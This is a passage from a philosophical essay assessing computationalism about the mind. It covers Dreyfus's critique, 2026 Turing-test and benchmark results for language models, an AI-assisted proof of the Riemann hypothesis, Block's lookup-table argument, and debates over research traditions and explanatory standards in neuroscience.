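Dreyfus and his brother Stuart developed the point about skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A learner driver changes gear at a certain speed because the instructor said so, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and often cannot state any rule. The Dreyfuses thought that the expert no longer follows rules, even unconsciously, and instead responds to a situation by its similarity to thousands of earlier ones. In one of their experiments, the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own. This is decent evidence that strong players do not need deliberate calculation to find good moves, but it is not evidence against fast, unconscious computation.

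Rule-based programs bore out much of what he said. The "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules, could diagnose blood infections or check orders for computer parts, but they gave absurd answers outside their narrow field because they had no rules for detecting questions outside it. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered millions of statements over several decades, but the system never matched a child's common sense.

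Such failures could not prove that the job was impossible, since the rules might have been too few or the computers too slow. Later work suggests that Dreyfus was right that writing rules by hand was the wrong method, but that he underestimated computers. Machines acquired much everyday knowledge once their builders stopped writing rules and let networks adjust their connections over enormous numbers of examples, which is close to how the Dreyfuses thought a driver improves. Yet a network is a program on a digital computer, and every step follows a rule. These rules are for multiplying and adding numbers and don't describe restaurants, so nobody could have found them by thinking about restaurants.

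In later work, Dreyfus used connectionist and dynamical models to explain everyday skills, such as the way people in a lift shuffle until they are a comfortable distance apart. Colombo and Piccinini take this as a sign that his real target was classical computationalism. But in the 1980s he and Stuart argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our bodies, needs and purposes. Language models have none of these and can still answer questions such as who should pay for the burnt hamburger, so the condition is too strong for conversation, though it could still hold for physical skills like standing in a lift.

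### The record in 2026

The best evidence on conversation comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released the main experiments in 2025. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, then judged which was the human. The 284 participants played 1,023 games. In some games, the researchers told the AI system to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

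| AI system | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real person, whereas random guessing would have picked each half the time. The researchers repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, and interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59 per cent of games and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

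Turing's threshold was only 30 per cent, and both of the stronger models reached it without playing a character. His date was about 25 years too early, and his estimate of the memory was further out. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion connection strengths, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he allowed. The test is also less demanding than he supposed. ELIZA, which mostly turns people's statements into questions, came within seven percentage points of his threshold, partly because some interrogators thought no AI would be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. A witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*,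 Bergen says that models may be able to appear human without being able to work out how, since they needed people to tell them.

Whether a mathematical proof is correct does not depend on anyone's impression of the prover. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof was found with the company's AI model Claude. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reported that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge posted it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen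 to AI* (2026) described the proof as unreadable to humans.

This result undoubtedly fulfills Simon and Newell's second prediction, 59 years late. Alpöge guided the work, but the AI model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier found the main algorithm for its refutation without human help. Neither result contradicts Lucas and Penrose, whose arguments concern what no machine could ever prove, but both make it very hard to maintain that discovering deep mathematics takes something that computers lack.

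*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that people find easy and models get wrong. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had failed it, and a group only if at least three out of four people had answered its original question correctly.

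The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a group of four versions of a question counted only if the model was right on all four tries at every version. This drop need not be a serious weakness, because few people would be right sixteen times running. Individual people, with one try at each question, answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. The best models therefore seem to be at least as accurate as an ordinary person, on questions that the researchers had selected because people could answer them and models could not.

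About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Extra reasoning time hardly helped with these. Cutting one Google model's reasoning time lowered its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks and by 3 points on vision. In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, a model either gave the standard solution to an altered version of a well-known riddle or accepted a false premise.

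Two OpenAI models without bodies, released within about four months of each other, scored 74 and 90 per cent on the vision groups by the strict measure. A difference that shrinks so fast is unlikely to reflect a fundamental limit, so the scores are evidence against the claim, which somebody who agreed with Dreyfus might make, that machines without bodies are bound to be weakest at perceiving.

### From what machines do to how people think

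Colombo and Piccinini argue that successes like these support computationalism. If minds are computing systems, a machine should be able to perform the same computations, or equivalent ones. So the more mental capacities machines exhibit, the more plausible the theory becomes.

If the computational theory of mind predicted that machines would succeed, their success supports it only to the extent that rival theories predicted something else. Dreyfus expected computers to fail at common sense, so their success counts against him. It doesn't count against Searle's argument, which already allowed for a program that answers perfectly, or against Seth's view that consciousness needs life, at least in the version that allows intelligence without life.

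Where the argument succeeds, it shows that computation can produce a capacity, but not that people produce it the same way. Chess is a clear example. In the 1957 address, Simon and Newell expected a single theory to explain human problem-solving and to guide programmers in simulating it. Simon's own chess programs accordingly imitated the way people look at a few promising moves, as IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* explains, while more powerful programs made up for their lack of chess knowledge with computing power. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Simon and Newell's first prediction thus came true by a method that nobody attributes to people, and psychologists learned almost nothing from it about how Kasparov thought.

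The results of Kelly and colleagues suggest that something similar is true of present models. People did worst on the mathematical and logical questions and best on the pictures, and models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). If a model and a person went through the same steps, we would expect them to have difficulty with the same questions. They may share a general method but have had very different practice, since a model has read far more than any person and has never had to look for a lost object. In that case, the similarity would have to show up elsewhere, for instance in response times or brain recordings.

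Sometimes a computation developed in AI does show up in the brain, as Sutton and Barto's learning rule did in the firing of dopamine cells. Colombo and Piccinini mention this as one of several cases in which AI has given brain scientists precise hypotheses. But the evidence that the rule explains how those cells fire came from experiments on animals, not from the success of programs that use the rule.

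So machines have removed one objection to the explanatory claim, the objection that no computation could do what people do. Colombo and Piccinini conclude that since AI seems to be possible, there must be "something right" about computationalism. That is fair if it means that critics can no longer say that computation could not possibly account for reasoning or conversation.

The failures of AI programs are no better as evidence. For decades critics cited them against the computational theory of mind, but AI's long failure at conversation ended without any change in the theory.

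### A machine that looks up its answers

Performance alone can't establish the sufficiency claim, because a machine might do everything that a thinker does without thinking. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) gives the best-known example. Suppose the conversation in a Turing test lasts an hour. Two people could type only a finite number of sensible conversations in that time. Imagine that a large team has written all of them out and stored them in a machine. Each time the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line.

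This machine would pass, and Block wrote that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote them. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of process that produces it, so no test of behaviour alone can define intelligence.

One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. In Jones and Bergen's longer test, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the interrogator. Even if interrogators had only a million sensible messages to choose from at each turn, the machine would need a stored answer for each of 10^66 possible conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Aaronson emphasizes this point. A machine of realistic size that can answer whatever people ask must work out its answers from something far smaller than a full list of them. Good performance in a long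 and varied test is therefore strong evidence about what happens inside a machine, though it doesn't define thinking.

That reply does not refute Block's conclusion, because anyone who disqualifies the table for its size is already judging the machine by how it works. But computationalists can accept the conclusion. Block was arguing against behaviourism, and his example is a problem only for those who infer a mind from performance without asking about the process. Looking up an entry is a computation too, but it is the wrong one, and computationalists say that the difference between the machine and a person who thinks of an answer should lie in the computation each carries out.

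Present models lie somewhere between a lookup table and a thinker who works everything out afresh. When a model gives the textbook solution to a riddle whose wording has changed, it behaves much as Block's machine would if the new version were missing from its table. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot have come from such a table, because there was no proof to store until November 2026.

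## How the research record has been judged

No single proof or experiment has settled whether computationalism has failed, so some philosophers have tried to judge its record as a whole. Two of its defenders, Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, have reviewed the main objections and concluded that the theory survives them, partly because they claim less for it than its founders did.

### Objections that share one form

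In 2010 Piccinini pointed out that many of the best-known objections have the same form: thinking includes some feature X, computation is not enough for X, so thinking is not computation. For Lucas and Penrose, X is mathematical insight. For Searle it is understanding, for Block the felt qualities of experience, and for Fodor abduction.

A defender can answer the objection that computation is not enough for X by denying that X is real, as illusionists do with qualia, by denying that X is part of thinking, or by arguing that computation is enough for X. These replies have to be made separately for each X. Piccinini prefers the general reply that even if computation is not enough for X, it may be enough for other capacities and may still be part of the explanation of X. Piccinini thinks that scientists already work on this assumption. A psychologist who explains how people parse sentences assumes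 that the words mean something and leaves it to others to explain how they come to mean it.

Piccinini gives up the claim that computation alone accounts for everything mental, which he says few people, if any, hold. That leaves the claim that computation helps explain the mind, which can't be refuted by finding a single mental feature that computation doesn't account for.

The philosopher Mark Sprevak warned Piccinini that this strategy "only goes so far", because if computation played only a minor part in explaining a few capacities, computationalism might still be true but would no longer be interesting. Piccinini agreed, and said that computation should contribute something to the hard problems, including consciousness and meaning. Its contribution to those two has so far been modest.

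Sprevak's warning also shows how loosely the explanatory claim uses the words "important" and "most". There is no agreed list of mental capacities to count. Someone who thinks feeling and meaning are central to the mind will rate computationalism low, and a psychologist who studies memory will rate it high, even if they agree on every fact. An earlier survey, Piccinini's *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, calls reports of the theory's demise "greatly exaggerated". It does not claim that surviving objections makes the theory true, and looks mainly to neuroscience for evidence in its favour.

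### Computationalism as a research tradition

Miłkowski (2018), in *From Computer Metaphor to Computational Modeling*, argues that "computational theory of mind" is a misnomer, because the general idea that brains compute predicts almost nothing about any particular brain. Miłkowski calls it a research tradition in which people build theories that do make predictions.

Philosophers of science have proposed tests for whether a research programme is failing. Imre Lakatos argued in the 1970s that scientists protect the core of a programme and adjust the assumptions around it when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures afterwards. Larry Laudan objected that the core changes too, and that a research tradition also makes progress by solving theoretical problems,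 such as a conflict between two of its own assumptions.

Miłkowski sides with Laudan, and the history of computationalism shows why. In 1970 the psychologist Michael Apter listed four ways computers resemble brains. Miłkowski keeps only one of them largely unchanged.

| Apter's likeness | Miłkowski's revision |
|---|---|
| Both are general-purpose devices | Nobody could show that people are universal machines, and a more limited flexibility is enough |
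| Both process information | Kept, though the information need not be about anything |
| Both can contain models of things | Left open, since some computationalists deny that brains represent anything |
| Both do complicated things through many simple operations | Dropped as a requirement, since a single neuron may do something complicated |

Miłkowski compares two models of memory as evidence of progress. From the 1960s, the biologist J. Z. Young described octopus memory in the language of computers. In his diagrams, cells that detect a shape connect to memory cells, which learn from taste or pain whether to make the octopus attack or retreat. Each unit was supposed to record one bit. Young never turned the diagrams into a working simulation, and they gave few precise predictions.

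The newer model is part of Spaun, a simulated brain of about 2.5 million neurons that Chris Eliasmith's group published in 2012. People who hear a list remember its first and last items best, and Spaun does the same. This pattern appeared only when the researchers ran the simulation, not from the model's equations alone, because the model neurons reached their maximum firing rate. On a fast test of memory for digits, 17 of the 22 human averages fell within the range expected from 40 runs of the model. Spaun also predicts how the firing of cells at the front of the brain should change while somebody holds a list in mind.

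Models have clearly improved since Young's diagrams, but this is weak evidence for the tradition as a whole. Miłkowski chose the two examples he compares to make the contrast dramatic, and computers improved enormously between them. The theories of how flies add directions and of what dopamine signals do better on Lakatos's test, because both made predictions that later experiments confirmed. Newell and Simon's symbol hypothesis has fared worse, because its defenders can now protect it only by letting almost any program count as a symbol system.

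Miłkowski also considers the complaint that computational neuroscientists still disagree about basic matters, which might suggest that their science is immature. Laudan noted that nearly every major science has had rival schools and disputes over its foundations, so disagreement alone is not a sign of decline.

### Whether the tradition could fail

A tradition that can replace its core as well as its outer assumptions seems able to absorb any failure. Miłkowski's own writings give critics some support for this charge. His 2017 conference paper surveyed the objections and treated one, that nobody had managed to give a machine common sense, as the most successful. In a footnote to the longer version, *Objections to Computationalism* (2018), he calls it a red herring, because human common sense could be computational even if no artificial computer ever had any. That is logically correct. The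 survey discusses 17 objections and finds that some defeat stronger versions of the theory, but that none shows there could be cognition without computation.

Miłkowski says computationalism would be refuted if information processing turned out to make no causal difference to cognition. But the paper defines information so broadly that anything that can be in different states carries it. Every causal process involves information in that sense, so computationalism could be false only if thinking had no causes. The paper applies the same definition to followers of James Gibson, who hold that people pick up information from their surroundings without processing it. Since an organism has to change its state in response to what it picks up, Miłkowski concludes that Gibson's view is no threat to computationalism. A definition that so easily makes the theory compatible with a view opposed to it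 cannot give the theory much content.

Miłkowski can make a narrower claim, that nervous systems are mechanisms whose *function* is to compute. This claim would fail if Cao's suspicion about the chemistry of neurons proved right for one capacity after another. The evidence for it covers only a few circuits in a few animals, whereas the broad claim covers everything. The statement that computationalism grows stronger every year is therefore unclear unless it specifies which claim is meant.

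Even without a single decisive test, scientists can judge a research tradition by asking whether its specific models survive attempts to refute them, and whether the people who replace a failed model learn from its failure. Both questions depend on what it takes for a model to explain something.

### One model, three standards

Some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond strongly to a bar at one angle, say vertical, and hardly at all to a horizontal bar. If an experimenter lays a horizontal bar across the vertical one, the cell's response drops. This is puzzling if the cell simply adds up its inputs, because the vertical bar is still there. In 1992 David Heeger explained it with a model called normalisation, which divides each cell's drive by the total drive of the cells around it:

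response = E / (σ² + sum of all the E's nearby)

E is the drive a cell gets from the eye, and σ² is a constant that sets how soon the cell approaches its maximum. In the table, σ² is 1 and the other numbers are invented. There are only two cells, one for each angle.

| Picture | Drive to vertical cell | Drive to horizontal cell | Response of vertical cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 10 | 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
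| Stronger vertical bar | 20 | 0 | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Vertical and horizontal bars | 10 | 10 | 10/21 = 0.48 |

The second bar nearly halves the response, although the vertical cell's own drive has not changed. The model also accounts for how a cell's response levels off as a bar becomes more distinct.

Whether normalisation *explains* these facts depends on the standard of explanation. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, David Kaplan and Carl Craver require a plausible mapping between the elements of a model and the parts of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, without which the model only redescribes what happens. Normalisation partly meets this standard. E corresponds to a cell's excitatory input, and Heeger proposed that the division comes from neighbouring cells inhibiting one another. But in 2002 Heeger and two colleagues suggested a different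 mechanism that fits the same equation, in which the connections carrying signals into the cortex weaken with use, so that the second bar weakens connections that also carry signals from the first.

Woodward (1997) proposes another standard, that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The model can be used to answer such questions well for pictures, since anyone can put in a new pair of bars and work out the response. It does less well for interventions on the brain, because their effects depend on what causes the division. If the neighbours cause it, silencing them should restore the full response to 0.91. If tired connections cause it, silencing the neighbours should make little difference. Applying Woodward's standard to the brain therefore raises the same question about mechanism that Kaplan and Craver ask.

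The last standard is unification, which means bringing many findings under one account. Normalisation does best here. Louie and Glimcher (2019) report that researchers have found it in several sensory systems and brain regions, and in attention and decision-making. For decisions, E is the value of an option. With two options worth 10 and 8, the responses are 0.53 and 0.42. A third option worth 6 lowers them to 0.40 and 0.32. This narrows the gap, so people should pick the best option less reliably. Louie's group reported such an effect in 2013, but Sebastian Gluth's group could not reproduce it in 2020.

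A shared equation can also mislead. Many enzyme reactions level off in speed as the enzyme fills up with the substance it works on, and the formula has the same form as the one used for visual cells. No one infers from this that enzymes and visual cells are doing the same thing. Fitting one equation to many cases supports a claim about brains only if the cases have more in common than the equation.

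Philosophers disagree about which standard should apply. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that a model like normalisation explains why a circuit is organised as it is, for instance because dividing keeps a cell's responses within its limited range. That explanation holds whichever mechanism does the dividing. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the idea that such cases call for a separate kind of explanation. Ross (2014) supports Chirimuuta's side in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, using a dynamical model that explains without meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Brun compares several accounts in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* and concludes that many, but not all, can meet the criteria for causal explanation.

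The choice of standard affects the verdict on both computationalism and its rivals. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the equation for wagging fingers explains little until somebody finds what its two constants correspond to in the nervous system. The standard also counts against computational models. Miłkowski, who wants modellers to meet the mechanistic standard, expects most research to fall short of it "for a long time to come".

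### Useful simplifications

Chirimuuta's more general criticism is that computational models are useful simplifications which scientists should not take as literal truths about the brain. According to Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Chirimuuta argues in *The Brain Abstracted* that the brain is too complicated to study without simplifying it. Computational modellers do this partly by separating the parts of the brain that process information from those that do not. If they then report that the brain consists of information processors and parts that support them, they are reporting a division they introduced themselves.

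The fact that a model simplifies does not settle much, as Figdor's title suggests. A map of an underground railway distorts distances but shows the stations in the right order, so travellers can take it literally about the order. Each model needs to be judged by which of its features would remain if the simplifications were removed.

Chirimuuta's worry is strongest when the experiment itself simplifies what is being studied. Neuroscientists often hold an animal still, show it the same few pictures hundreds of times and average the results. Any tidy relation they find between the pictures and the neurons' firing may depend on those conditions, as Brette argued about neurons that seem to encode angles. Researchers can check this by changing the conditions. The fly's system for adding directions passed such a test when a second group found the same arrangement in flies that were walking rather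 than flying on a tether. Few computational models of human thinking have been tested in a comparable way.

### Computation as something people do

In *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*, Hutto, Myin and colleagues argue that computation depends on cognition, rather than the reverse. They start from the original meaning of "computer", a person who calculates with symbols on paper. On their view, the marks count as a calculation because of a social practice with standards of right and wrong. A child's sums are in base ten and not base thirteen because of how the child and the community use numerals. Calculators compute because people built them for use in that practice. On this account, brains do not compute even when someone does sums silently, because the person, not the brain, does the calculating.

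Their case against the alternatives addresses the main theories of computation in turn. If computing requires representation, defenders must explain how brain states got their content before there were any social practices, and no such explanation has won acceptance. If computing requires only the right causal organisation, too many things count as computing. The balls on a pool table could then count as adding vectors, which explains nothing about pool. If computing requires states that are independent of their material, as on the mechanistic account, they object that a neuron can respond only to physical things and that material independence is a feature of our descriptions.

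They are right about what neurons respond to, but less follows from this than they suggest. A lock responds to a particular piece of metal, but any rigid key of the same shape would open it, which is useful for a locksmith to know. A mechanist needs only the corresponding claim about neurons, that some differences between signals affect the next cell and others do not, and experimenters can test it.

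The proposal about social practices is harder to dismiss as a claim about the word "computation", since people were calculating long before anyone described nerves that way. As a theory of what brains do, it offers very little detail. Hutto and colleagues describe neural activity as coordinated cascades that shape an organism's responses. The fly's circuit fits that description, but to predict where its travel signal will point after an experimenter silences two groups of cells, a researcher has to add up the remaining arrows, and that calculation is the computational model. Hutto and colleagues could accept the arithmetic as a mere description, but they would then agree with computationalists about everything an experiment could show.

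### How far the rivals reach

In June 2026 the University of Antwerp hosted a two-day workshop of 18 talks for people looking beyond neural computation. Brette and Chirimuuta gave the keynotes, and Myin and his co-author Farid Zahnoun also spoke. Other talks covered metabolism, the electric fields through which neighbouring neurons affect one another, and biological autonomy, an approach that starts from how living things maintain themselves. Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter gave a talk called "The Brain is a Semantic Engine", a title that makes meaning central again. The critics are active and share several complaints, but they have no shared theory that could replace computationalism.

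No rival approach has matched the range of the computational theory of mind. Psychologists and neuroscientists have computational models of searching a remembered list, learning what predicts a reward, judging depth, parsing sentences and choosing between gambles. The rivals' best results are on coordinating limbs, reaching and catching. Biological autonomy is more ambitious because it offers an account of what cognition is, but so far it has produced few predictions about how quickly or accurately people will perform a task.

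The range of tasks that computational models cover is a weaker argument for the theory than it looks. Computational modelling is flexible enough that almost any task is easy to model, and several generations of researchers have trained in it. A fairer comparison would count only models that correctly predicted the effect of interfering with a mechanism. Computationalists would have few such models, though more than their rivals.

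### What philosophers said in a survey

David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers survey in 2020, and 1,785 of them, about 23 per cent, responded. Physicalism, the view that everything mental is physical, was accepted or leaned towards by 52 per cent, and non-physicalism by 32 per cent. On the Chinese room question, which fewer people answered, 67 per cent said that the room does not understand Chinese and 18 per cent said it does. Functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, with 33 per cent.

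These answers bear on computationalism only indirectly. Physicalists can reject it, as Searle did, and functionalists need not be physicalists. Someone who denies that the room understands Chinese may still accept the explanatory claim, as Fodor did. The survey did not ask whether computation explains most mental capacities or include the psychologists and neuroscientists who build the models. It also took place two years before ChatGPT made talking to a machine an everyday experience.

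Even a survey with a better question would produce weak evidence, because people who have read the same article and heard the same replies to it do not make independent judgements. Habits of speech may also influence them. Finley (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, argues that thinking of the mind in terms of computers may be one reason people resist theories that give the body a larger role. A survey in the 1940s, when behaviourism dominated American psychology, would probably have gone heavily against theories of inner processes, yet thirty years later computationalism was close to orthodoxy.
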